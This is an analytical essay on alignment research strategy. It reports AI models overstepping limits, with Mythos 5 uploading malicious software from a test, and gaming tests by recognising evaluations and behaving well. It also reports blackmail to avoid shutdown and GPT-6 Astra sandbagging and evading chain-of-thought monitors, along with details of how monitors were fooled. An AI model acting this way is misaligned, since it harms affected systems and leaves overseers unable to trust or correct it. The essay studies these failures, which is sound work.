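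OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It eventually found four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe.

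Even evidence from real failures can go unnoticed. US Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic later found another from January that had gone unnoticed for seven months.

Once people knew about the incidents, they could learn quite a lot about particular methods. One of Anthropic's monitors read Mythos 5's written reasoning along with its actions, and it flagged only about 1% of what the model did. Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the monitor's input, the monitor flagged about half. This is clear evidence against one way of using a popular method, and researchers could find it only because they had a real failure to test the monitor on.

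Anthropic also tested a possible cause by training a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did. This supports the view that repairing flawed exercises prevents some serious misbehavior. But Anthropic found no single cause for what Mythos 5 had done.

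In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. However, the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation wasn't real. It's therefore hard to know what they would do in a real one.

Anthropic's own judgment also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude had apparently thought it was in a simulation. By September it thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased, and that Anthropic should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed. Anthropic corrected itself within weeks because it had the transcripts and could rerun the models from different points. A similar misjudgment about a system that didn't yet exist would have been much harder to correct.

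### Measurable failures and unsolved cases

Alignment therefore contains at least two very different research problems, and the argument for stubbornness applies to them differently.

| What the models require | Failures with a good test | Systems too capable for people to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rival approaches | Many training methods | Several agendas, often complementary |
| Evidence only from pursuit | Yes, but trying a method can take under an hour | Yes, and it may take years |
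| Results that favor the better approach | Usually, within days | Uncertain, since tests may mislead everyone |
| Time to agree | Usually enough | Depends on how fast AI improves |

When a failure has a good test, a neglected idea doesn't need a champion, because anyone who thinks it might work can ask an agent to try it. The unsolved cases lack this shortcut. Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to optimize if a failure is so new or rare that nobody has built a test for it. Other failures may appear only when a system works for days at a time, so each experiment would be slow. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

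Researchers can sometimes turn a problem where progress is hard to check into one where it can be measured. Anthropic now tests its models on a cybersecurity exercise that has no permitted solution and gives mixed signals about whether it is real, which it had never done before the incidents. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also describes agents that outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. This task is a measurable version of the problem of supervising systems more capable than ourselves. But someone has to judge whether success on the measurable version will carry over to the real problem, and that judgment is also hard to check.

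### How much time is there?

Slow agreement does more harm if powerful AI is only a few years away, and forecasts differ widely. According to a May 2026 article in The Decoder, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028. Among the later forecasts, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records.

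These forecasts are about different events, and neither is a safe basis for planning the whole field. The institute's panel used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and its dates assume that this happens before 2100. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Clark helps run a company trying to build such systems.

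The date powerful AI arrives can change which agenda is the better choice. Suppose one agenda needs ten years of work and then has a 20% chance of succeeding, while another needs two years and has a 10% chance. If there is a 60% chance that powerful AI arrives after the two years but before the ten, the slow agenda's chance of succeeding in time falls to 8%, and the quick one looks better. If there is only a 10% chance of this, the slow agenda's chance is 18%, and it is clearly worth persisting with. If the first forecast is right, someone who keeps working on the slow agenda may have judged it correctly but overestimated how much time she has.

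Automated researchers could change this calculation by doing ten years of work in two. They are most likely to reach that speed where experiments are short and results are easy to score, so the unsolved cases may benefit the least.

A field with only a few years left can still benefit from covering several approaches. The ten researchers who split between two approaches had a better chance than ten who all worked on one, and they never had to agree. But with so little time, the field can't count on a stubborn minority eventually persuading everyone else.

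## How have champions shaped which alignment agendas last?

An alignment agenda that takes years and gets weak feedback lasts only if somebody keeps working on it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers about 70 agendas and estimates how many full-time researchers worked on most of them in the year to November 2025. Eighteen agendas, including nearly all the theoretical ones, had at most ten, while more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, worked on adjusting models' behavior through training.

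Three entries name only one researcher. Steve Byrnes studies how the brain produces social instincts, Abram Demski studies how an AI system could modify itself without changing its goals, and Jeremy Gillen studies how to build systems that accept correction. Four more entries name two people. However, the number of names is a poor guide to how much an agenda depends on its champion. For example, one of those four entries covers the written principles that AI companies train their models to follow, and Anthropic and OpenAI fund that work themselves.

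The estimates are rough because Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and counted only public work. A commenter found invented paper titles in one entry, which now lists real ones. The reviews can also omit agendas that people are still working on. A researcher commented on *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024* that it had missed their agenda, which the previous year's review had listed. The 2025 review's categories are "less charisma-based" than before, according to its *Methodology* page, so a champion's personal program may be hidden inside a broader category.

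### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

The best-documented change of direction involves a popular agenda, sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A neural network represents its input as long lists of numbers called activations, and a single number can contribute to many concepts. An SAE is a second, simpler network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each item, called a latent, would match one recognizable concept, so that they could look inside a model for concepts such as deception.

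Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs. Its two main goals, according to an early progress update, were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team changed course in March 2025, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*.

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious problems, they should already make something new possible. So they chose a practical task where they expected SAEs to have an advantage, which was recognizing when a user wants help with something harmful. The competing method was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, with weights learned from labeled examples. The SAE version used only a few latents, which they expected to make it less sensitive to accidental patterns in the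 training examples and therefore better on unfamiliar ones.

They trained both on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous sentence in capital letters.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with a single latent couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues then checked whether the comparison was unfair because they hadn't trained the SAEs on real chat responses. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap. In Lakatos's terms, they had changed an assumption in the protective belt, but the prediction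 still failed.

Smith and colleagues changed direction partly because other researchers had also got poor results when they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to make models forget information or to steer their behavior. They argued that no single failure proved much, but that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. They kept SAEs as a tool, mainly for exploring puzzling behavior, and suspected that the field had over-invested in them.

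Some of the other negative evidence came from people who had hoped for the opposite. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had at first looked promising. Nanda co-wrote the paper, which came out of a research training program where he was the mentor, according to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*. The post also admits that "we really wanted SAEs to win!" Early results had often favored SAEs, but the advantage disappeared once the team found a strong method to compare them with. In this case, supporters did much of the checking that Hull expected rivals to do.

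By July 2025, Nanda no longer hoped that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, turned this view into a strategy for the whole team. The team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" with SAEs. It had measured how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations without knowing how accurate they needed to be for any particular purpose.

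The team now wanted each project to succeed at a proxy task, a test on current models that stands in for a problem with future ones. One of its examples came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehavior in existing alignment tests because it often recognized the tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with being tested from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They found the best pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts. SAEs did no better, despite years of effort to improve them.

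Later evidence has also been unfavorable to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

Even so, the agenda didn't end when a prominent team stepped back. Arb Research estimated that 50 to 100 people worked on SAEs and related methods in 2025, compared with 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability. The 44 SAE outputs it lists include several critical studies and some work from before March, so they don't show that researchers ignored the bad news. But a field can clearly keep working on a method after some of its leading users lose faith in it.

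Some researchers at OpenAI still pursue the more ambitious kind of interpretability, and there is a reasonable case for it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers compare every method with simpler ones on practical tasks, the methods that survive will be the ones that score well, which may not be the ones that help people understand models. Google DeepMind had already answered that a proxy task can test understanding, for example by giving a model a hidden goal and asking other researchers to find it. It also accepts that full reverse-engineering might work with more time. Because each company is trying a different approach, the field has some of the variety that Kitcher wanted without anyone having had to be overconfident.

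It's hard to tell whether the team had been overconfident about SAEs. It wrote that it had seen them as a potential path to interpreting any activation, which it could have written whether it thought success was likely or unlikely. Its prediction about unfamiliar prompts was wrong, but one wrong prediction is weak evidence of poor calibration. Even if the team did overrate SAEs, its overconfidence wouldn't be the useful kind, because SAEs were one of the most crowded approaches in the field.

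### Three small theoretical agendas

The case for champions is stronger where few people would otherwise do the work. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers people and AI systems and defines what it means for them to be aligned. The agenda includes infra-Bayesianism, a way of reasoning for agents that can't describe the world precisely enough to assign every claim a single probability.

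Suppose an agent can bet $10 at even odds, and knows only that its chance of winning is between 40% and 70%. An agent that settles on 55% expects to gain $1, so it takes the bet. An infra-Bayesian agent judges the bet by the worst case in that range, a 40% chance of winning, which gives an expected loss of $2, so it declines. Kosoy and her colleagues want to prove that infra-Bayesian agents perform well even when none of their hypotheses fully describes the world.

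Arb Research estimates that three people work on this agenda. Several funders support them, including Coefficient Giving and ARIA, so the agenda doesn't depend on one funder's taste. But it probably depends on Kosoy, since few people have the expertise to take over.

John Wentworth is the best-known champion of natural abstractions, the idea that different minds studying the same world will tend to arrive at many of the same concepts. If so, researchers might be able to find human concepts inside an AI system and use them to specify its goals. Arb Research estimates that one to ten people work on this. It lists as relevant the hypothesis that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they improve. Evidence for that would be encouraging, but networks could resemble one another without having the human concepts that matter most for alignment.

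Wentworth has been unusually clear about his confidence. In 2021 he wrote that his overall plan for alignment, which centered on this work, had a better than even chance of working in time. Many alignment researchers would consider that estimate too high, but the question isn't settled, and he may have had reasons that his colleagues lacked or weighed differently.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies what it calls heuristic explanations of neural networks. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, researchers who test it on a million random inputs have only a 0.1% chance of seeing the disaster. ARC wants to estimate the probability of such events by analyzing how the network works. It is currently trying to find a method whose estimates are provably at least as accurate as those from random testing.

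This standard is fairly demanding for a theoretical agenda, because other people can see whether ARC has met it. The agenda also rests on a conjecture, Eric Neyman's computational no-coincidence principle. Roughly, if a computation has a property that would be an outrageous coincidence in a random computation, then there is an explanation of that property that a computer can check quickly. A convincing counterexample would be a serious problem for ARC.

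Champions give critics something definite to criticize. David Matolcsi has written detailed critiques of ARC's agenda and Kosoy's, which he could hardly have done if nobody had developed the ideas far enough to have identifiable weaknesses. Arb Research lists his critique of ARC's agenda among that agenda's outputs for the year. Champions can also criticize their own work. Max Harms proposed making acceptance of human correction an AI system's only goal, and later published a post about his proposal called *Serious Flaws in CAST*.

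### When champions leave or change their minds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did theoretical alignment research for years before most of today's agendas existed. In 2020 it said that its main research push, begun in 2017, had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Its team working on the theory of agents left later that year.

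By the time MIRI dropped the agenda, its leaders had publicly given up hope in much of it, so they weren't overconfident in their own program. The ideas survived the loss of institutional support, and some of MIRI's researchers carried on elsewhere. Arb Research's 2025 list includes several former MIRI researchers, such as Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant, and it lists work by Eisenstat and Garrabrant under natural abstractions.

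OpenAI's Superalignment project ended more abruptly. In July 2023 the company announced a team that would try to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years, using 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI abandoned the program, as Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) reports. In 2025 Arb Research found no named successor.

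This agenda seems to have died because its champions left, but they may have left partly because their employer had already stopped supporting the work. Leike wrote at the time that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. He went on to lead an alignment team at Anthropic, and other researchers have continued one of the project's main ideas, using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. The four-year deadline was a goal, so it doesn't tell us how likely Leike and Sutskever thought they were to succeed.

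ARC has done better so far. Its founder, Paul Christiano, left in 2024 for a government job, but the 2025 review names five other people working on heuristic explanations, including Jacob Hilton and Neyman. A champion who recruits colleagues and explains the ideas clearly can make an agenda less dependent on one person.

Suppose each leader of an agenda has a 15% chance of leaving in any year. A single leader has a 44% chance of still being there after five years. With two leaders, the chance that at least one remains is 69%, and with three it is 83%. The figures for two and three leaders may be too high, because they assume that leaders leave independently, and Sutskever and Leike left in the same month.

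### What champions cost a field

A well-known champion can attract students who want a respected mentor, suitable projects and a good chance of a job, largely regardless of the agenda's prospects. This seems likely to have contributed to the crowding around SAEs, though nobody has measured how many people chose them for such reasons. A champion's influence can also help a field correct itself. Nanda mentored newcomers whose results counted against SAEs, and his team later publicly urged other interpretability researchers to become more pragmatic.

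Skills can also outlast an agenda. Google DeepMind argues that people who have spent years trying to reverse-engineer models are good at manipulating model internals and testing explanations of strange behavior. Both skills are useful for problems such as models recognizing when they are being tested. Some of the time spent on a failed agenda is therefore useful, but this is a weak reason to persist with one, since researchers might have learned the same skills on a better agenda.

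The more serious problem is vague standards for failure. A champion who believes an approach will eventually work can treat every disappointing result as a reason to improve the method. Sometimes this is right, and Smith and colleagues wrote that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. But if an agenda's supporters never say what would count against it, the field can't learn much from its failures. The 2025 review's list of inactive work has only two entries, although other agendas may have ended quietly or become part of other categories.

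A field can support neglected ideas without such strong attachments. AE Studio, for example, has about 15 people looking for promising alignment ideas that others have overlooked, and it isn't committed to a particular agenda. This should make it easier to drop an idea that fails. This approach may work less well for agendas like infra-Bayesianism, which a newcomer could need years to learn well enough to make progress.

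### Deciding in advance when to stop

Researchers can waste less effort on failing agendas by agreeing on stopping conditions before they know the results. A Google DeepMind team aims to explore a topic for two weeks, then looks for a proxy task that could confirm what it thinks it has learned. If it can't find one, it moves on. Developing a new mathematical theory takes far longer than two weeks, but researchers working on one could set a similar condition with a deadline measured in years.

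A good condition refers to results, not to how promising the work feels. Suppose a sound approach passes a certain kind of test 60% of the time and an unsound one passes 10% of the time. A calibrated researcher initially gives the approach a 20% chance of being sound, while its champion gives it 80%. If the tests are independent and both researchers update correctly, each failure lowers their estimates as follows.

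| Failed tests | Calibrated researcher | Overconfident champion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 10% | 64% |
| 2 | 5% | 44% |
| 3 | 2% | 26% |
| 4 | 1% | 14% |

If each stops when their credence falls below 15%, the calibrated researcher stops after one failure and the champion after four. If they agree to stop after three failures in a row, they stop together, even though the champion still gives the approach a 26% chance of success. The rule would end 73% of unsound approaches after the first three tests, but only 6% of sound ones. A field could then benefit from the champion's enthusiasm for a limited time without correcting the champion's beliefs.

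This works only if the tests differ enough to give separate evidence. Together, the negative results on SAEs were fairly convincing because they came from several different tasks. Champions can also explain away a failed test by calling it unfair, so they should agree to the test beforehand and preferably let somebody else run it.

A plan for a new interpretability method might give the team 18 months to find hidden goals in models that another group has trained. It would specify the strongest simple method for comparison, such as questioning the model, and how much the new method must outperform it. The group that trained the models would judge the results, since it would know the right answers. For an agenda such as ARC's, the plan could require a proof or a successful estimate on small networks by a certain date.

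Even a fair test can come too early, as many tests of neural networks would have around 2000. So a stopping condition might reduce a team from six people to one instead of ending the work, and it should include criteria for expanding the team again. Smith and colleagues did something like this for SAEs, saying they might return if they found a particularly important and tractable research direction, or if somebody made significant progress on the method's main flaws.

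## Does optimism about one's own agenda breed complacency about AI risk?

A stopping rule limits how long a champion spends on a failing agenda, but her optimism can do harm before she stops if it makes her, her colleagues or the public less worried about AI than they should be. For example, she might help persuade a company to train or release a system it otherwise wouldn't have.

### Ten agendas

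Suppose ten researchers each give their own alignment agenda a 40% chance of success. If the agendas succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Someone who believed all ten researchers would therefore be almost certain that at least one agenda will work. If the true chance is 5% each, the chance that all ten fail is about 60%.

| Assumption about the ten agendas | Chance that at least one succeeds |
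|---|---|
| 40% each, independent | 99.4% |
| 40% for one's own, 5% for each of the others, independent | 62.2% |
| 5% each, independent | 40.1% |
| 5% each, with a 70% chance that one obstacle blocks them all | 25.2% |

Real agendas probably aren't independent. For example, many might fail if future systems could recognize every test and behave well until it was over. If a shared obstacle has a 70% chance of blocking all ten agendas, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 30%. A champion who gives her own agenda a 40% chance would then be too optimistic, because it faces the same obstacle.

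Few people believe every champion, and a champion may doubt everyone's agenda except her own. In that case she thinks there is a 38% chance that all ten will fail, when the true chance is 60%, but even 38% is alarming. She may also worry that AI companies won't use her method or that she won't finish in time. So a researcher can greatly overrate her own agenda without becoming complacent about AI risk.

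### Hopeful researchers who are still worried

Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, has for years championed building AI systems that can do alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he wrote that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever. One reason was automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, Claude models improved a great deal between May and November 2025. Fairly simple additions to their training had also nearly eliminated agentic misalignment, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. Earlier that year, he had been nervous enough to write a memo to his colleagues, which he now thinks aged badly.

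But he also wrote that nobody has solved the problem of aligning systems whose actions people can't understand. His team had made little progress on tasks without clear right answers, despite working on them for much of 2025. He hoped that people won't have to align a superintelligence directly, and will only need an AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust more than themselves. He worried that AI might soon improve so quickly that little time would be left to do this.

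One of the Claude security incidents that Anthropic later discovered happened in the same month Leike published his essay. The incident suggests that good scores on known failures reveal little about failures nobody is measuring. It doesn't contradict Leike's measurements, and he had called the audits very imperfect.

Evan Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, agreed that most current models are pretty well aligned. He argued that researchers simply haven't reached the parts of the problem that they expected to be hard. In early 2024, he had given three ways that AI systems might become misaligned these chances of being catastrophic:

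- 5–10% for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text
- 10–15% for later training that accidentally favors a harmful persona
- 20–25% for training systems to pursue goals in the world over long periods

By November 2025 he had lowered his estimate for the first to 1–5%, because much larger models still hadn't developed aims of their own from pretraining. The third still worried him most, and companies had hardly begun that kind of training.

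Hubinger didn't combine these estimates. If we take the middle of each range, treat the three risks as independent and leave the last two unchanged, the total risk falls from 37% to 34%. Nearly two years of good news about pretraining make little difference to the total because pretraining was already the smallest of the three risks.

Hubinger supports automating alignment research, but he thinks people must also keep working on the hard problems themselves, because otherwise they won't know what to ask the automated researchers for or how to judge the results. Leike, who commented on Hubinger's draft, seems to disagree with him more about emphasis than about the facts, and neither thinks the danger has passed.

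*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly describes models as becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. For example, if a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one and people give it three times as much work, the number of incidents rises by half.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some researchers have become less worried about AI risk. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a program director at ARIA, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Garriga-Alonso thought the field's current methods would be enough, and Dalrymple's estimate assumed no further progress on alignment, so neither seems to have been reassured by faith in his own agenda. If they are wrong,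 the cause may instead be too much confidence in how today's models behave.

### What surveys of alignment researchers show

In 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that they were most excited about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what AI systems can and will do. They generally didn't think that the field was on track to solve alignment, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Roughly two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. So researchers as a group could be enthusiastic about particular approaches and still be pessimistic about the field as a whole.

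The survey is good evidence that the two attitudes can coexist, but AE Studio recruited people through forum posts and had an interest in the result because it works on neglected approaches itself. None of the survey's seven headline results compares a researcher's confidence in her own agenda with her estimate of the overall risk. The average could also hide a group of researchers who are very confident in their own agendas and worry less than everyone else.

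In a smaller 2021 survey, 11 of 19 safety and strategy researchers at five well-known organizations gave a greater than 10% chance that unsolved technical safety problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). The person who reported this figure had expected more than 80% to give an answer that high. Even people who know the field well can therefore misjudge how worried their colleagues are, although 19 answers are too few to say much about the field.

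A survey could test for complacency by asking each researcher how likely it is that her own agenda will work, that any agenda will work, and that AI will cause a catastrophe. Her colleagues would also rate her agenda's chances. If researchers who rated their own agendas far above their colleagues' ratings also tended to think catastrophe less likely, that would be some evidence that optimism about one's own work lowers concern about AI risk. But they might have good reasons for both opinions.

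### How overconfidence spreads

A champion can also affect other people's confidence. *The social transmission of overconfidence* (Cheng, Anderson, Tenney and colleagues, 2021) reports six studies of overplacement, which is ranking oneself too high among other people.

In the first, 104 students guessed strangers' personalities from photographs and estimated how well they had done compared with other students. They then worked with a randomly chosen partner for 15 minutes and estimated their original performance again. Before working together, partners were no more alike in overplacement than chance would predict. Afterward, their overplacement was moderately correlated (0.32).

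The second study was an experiment in which Cheng and colleagues asked 425 people to guess other people's weight from photographs. Some first saw the answers of an invented partner who performed at about the 25th percentile, better than only a quarter of participants. She ranked herself at about the 90th percentile in one version and, correctly, near the 27th in another. The participants then guessed two new weights and ranked themselves.

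People who saw the overconfident partner ranked themselves 15 percentile points too high on average, those who saw the calibrated one ranked themselves 11 points too low, and those who saw no partner were about right. The overconfident partner had this effect even though participants could see her true rank and could win money for ranking themselves accurately.

The later studies tested how far the effect reaches.

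- Cheng and colleagues showed 255 new people the real answers of participants from the second study. Those answers came from people who had seen either the overconfident partner or the calibrated one. The new participants overplaced themselves by 8.8 points more if the overconfident partner was at the start of the chain, although they never saw her.
- A partner who was confident and good at the task raised people's overplacement about as much as one who was confident and bad at it.
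- About three days after seeing an overconfident partner, people still ranked themselves 12.6 points higher, relative to their true rank, than people who had seen a calibrated one. They also ranked themselves 9 points higher on an unrelated word puzzle. Only half the original participants came back for this part.
- An overconfident partner from the participants' own university raised their overplacement by almost 20 points. One from a rival university had no detectable effect.

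These effects are large, but guessing weights is very different from judging a research program. Participants had almost no idea how good they were at guessing, so they had little reason not to follow a partner's example. Alignment researchers have more evidence about their own work, though often not much about whether it will succeed. The studies also measured overplacement, whereas the case for useful overconfidence depends mostly on researchers overestimating their program's chances.

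If something similar happens in research, it weakens the case that a field can benefit from a few overconfident people. The ten researchers did best when three overrated the unpopular approach, but worse than a calibrated group when all ten did. A field can't easily keep the number at three if confidence spreads. The result with rival universities is more encouraging, since it suggests a champion will influence her students and close colleagues more than people working on competing agendas.

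### Stated and private confidence

Researchers' public statements may not match their beliefs, as one of the Apollo scientists admitted. Rationalists have argued online about whether overstating one's confidence is deceit. The argument that it is deceit is that someone who claims to be sure when she is only hopeful misinforms others about the strength of her evidence.

One reply was that listeners may already adjust for overconfidence. Suppose everyone in a field says 80% when they mean 40%, and everyone halves the numbers they hear. A newcomer who says 40% and means it will mislead her colleagues, who will think she means 20%. This is a reasonable defense of how colleagues talk to one another, but a government minister who doesn't know the custom will take the 80% literally.

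The person who gave this reply was more worried that a campaign against overconfidence would punish any kind of confidence, including the confidence of people who have good evidence they can't easily explain. Another participant argued that a community needs some people who can produce ideas without worrying about being wrong. He asked listeners to score him separately on whether his claims were true and whether his ideas were good. He also thought people who work this way shouldn't make policy decisions.

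An investment analyst answered with the example of the models that banks used to estimate their losses before the 2008 financial crisis. In his experience, the people who build such models sometimes know about the flaws but overstate their confidence anyway, and the people who receive the results may not want to hear about uncertainty. Something similar could happen when a researcher describes an alignment method to her manager, who then describes it to the people who decide on a release. The researcher can reduce this risk by giving two figures, one based on her own impression and one that takes her colleagues' doubts into account.

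Social pressure can also make people understate their fears. One respondent to a 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers recalled giving some outcomes a 65% chance while expecting respected colleagues to say 10%. They reported their real estimates, but felt uneasy about making themselves or their community look strange. If others who felt this way lowered their estimates, researchers would seem less worried than they were.

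### When a laboratory relies on one method

Confidence in a method matters most when a company relies on it to decide what to train or release. For example, AI companies monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works, for signs that it intends harm. This works only as long as the model writes down what it is doing. Gizmodo notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile."

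GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an example of what they meant. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol at most output lengths.

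A better-aligned model can be more dangerous if it is harder to monitor. Suppose an old model attempts something harmful 100 times in a million tasks and monitors catch 90% of the attempts, so 10 get through. A new model makes only 50 attempts in a million tasks, but monitors catch 70% of them, so 15 get through.

The loss of monitorability also makes it harder to know how much alignment has improved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol did. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could reflect what Astra left out of that reasoning. OpenAI also had other evidence of improvement, including tests in which Astra was better at staying within its authorized limits.

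OpenAI went ahead with the release. It treats alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an extra layer, and it extended monitoring to all external use where Astra can use tools. It also concluded that researchers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. These steps don't sound complacent, but OpenAI still released its most capable model as one of its safeguards was getting weaker.

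Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same parts of a network repeatedly, allowing a model to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that competitors would take the technique further, until people could no longer read the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organization, urged Pachocki to lead an effort to set an industry standard.

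A company can make its reliance on a method easier to see by writing a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If a safety case claimed that the company would notice sabotage in a model's chain of thought, results like Astra's would show that this claim needs new evidence. A company with only a general sense that its model is well monitored can more easily carry on as before.

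### Evidence against complacency

OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test. The pause shows that a company can be hopeful about its technical work and still respond to an alarming result, but it doesn't show that the company would have paused without one.

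Pachocki seems both hopeful and alarmed. In a September essay on OpenAI's website, he wrote that the company would keep looking for technical solutions to alignment and monitoring, and would hold back further scaling if necessary. He also called for "extreme caution" and worried that nobody is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. Six days after the Astra release, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. A company may have commercial reasons to want a say in such rules, so this is weaker evidence of alarm than a costly pause would be.

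Optimism about alignment can make people more eager to act. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, told Transformer that methods for overseeing stronger systems had worked better than he expected. He also thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and could fall to about 7% with international coordination and a large investment in safety. Someone who thought alignment was hopeless would have less reason to ask for that investment.

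### Separating explorers from evaluators

One remedy is to separate the roles of exploring agendas, advising on risk and making decisions, and give each to a different person. An explorer could then be as hopeful as she needs to be to keep working. She would explain her method and its results to an evaluator with no stake in it, who would estimate how much protection it provides. A third person would decide whether to release the system. The explorer's 40% would affect how she spends her own time, but it wouldn't directly enter anyone's estimate of the danger.

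This division already exists to some extent, since Hubinger's team tests alignment work that other people at Anthropic produce. But the two groups share an employer, and Cheng and colleagues found that people pick up confidence from members of their own group. People also rated the overconfident partners as the least influential, so evaluators might not notice this influence. An evaluator from a rival agenda would be less exposed to it, though she might underrate the method because she wants her own to win.

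Outside evaluators can help if companies give them enough access and take their findings seriously. Companies promised little of this in their early policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of these policies, in which companies said they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. That is a much weaker commitment than giving someone outside the company the power to stop a release.

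Some agendas may have no qualified judges except the people who work on them. Anyone able to judge infra-Bayesianism in detail, for example, probably helped to develop it. Senior researchers also tend to do several jobs at once. Leike runs a research team, helps develop the tests that measure its progress, and tells the public how alignment is going. Pachocki leads research at a company that builds the systems he warns about. Excluding such people from decisions would remove much of the knowledge that good decisions require.

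A researcher with several roles could try to keep them separate in her mind. One participant in an online discussion of overconfidence described trying to feel more confident in their abilities while keeping their beliefs accurate. They thought this suited people searching for radical new ideas, but that people who give advice have less freedom to do it because it could distort their estimates. Someone who does both has to accept that risk or give up some of the motivation that confidence provides. She can at least write down her estimates before a project begins and ask someone else to assess the finished work.

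A reader who replied to Leike's essay argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticize one another. Automated research could weaken this correction. If copies of one model, or closely related models, do most alignment research, they may all make the same subtle errors. A company could assign some copies to explore and others to evaluate, but that wouldn't make their judgments independent.
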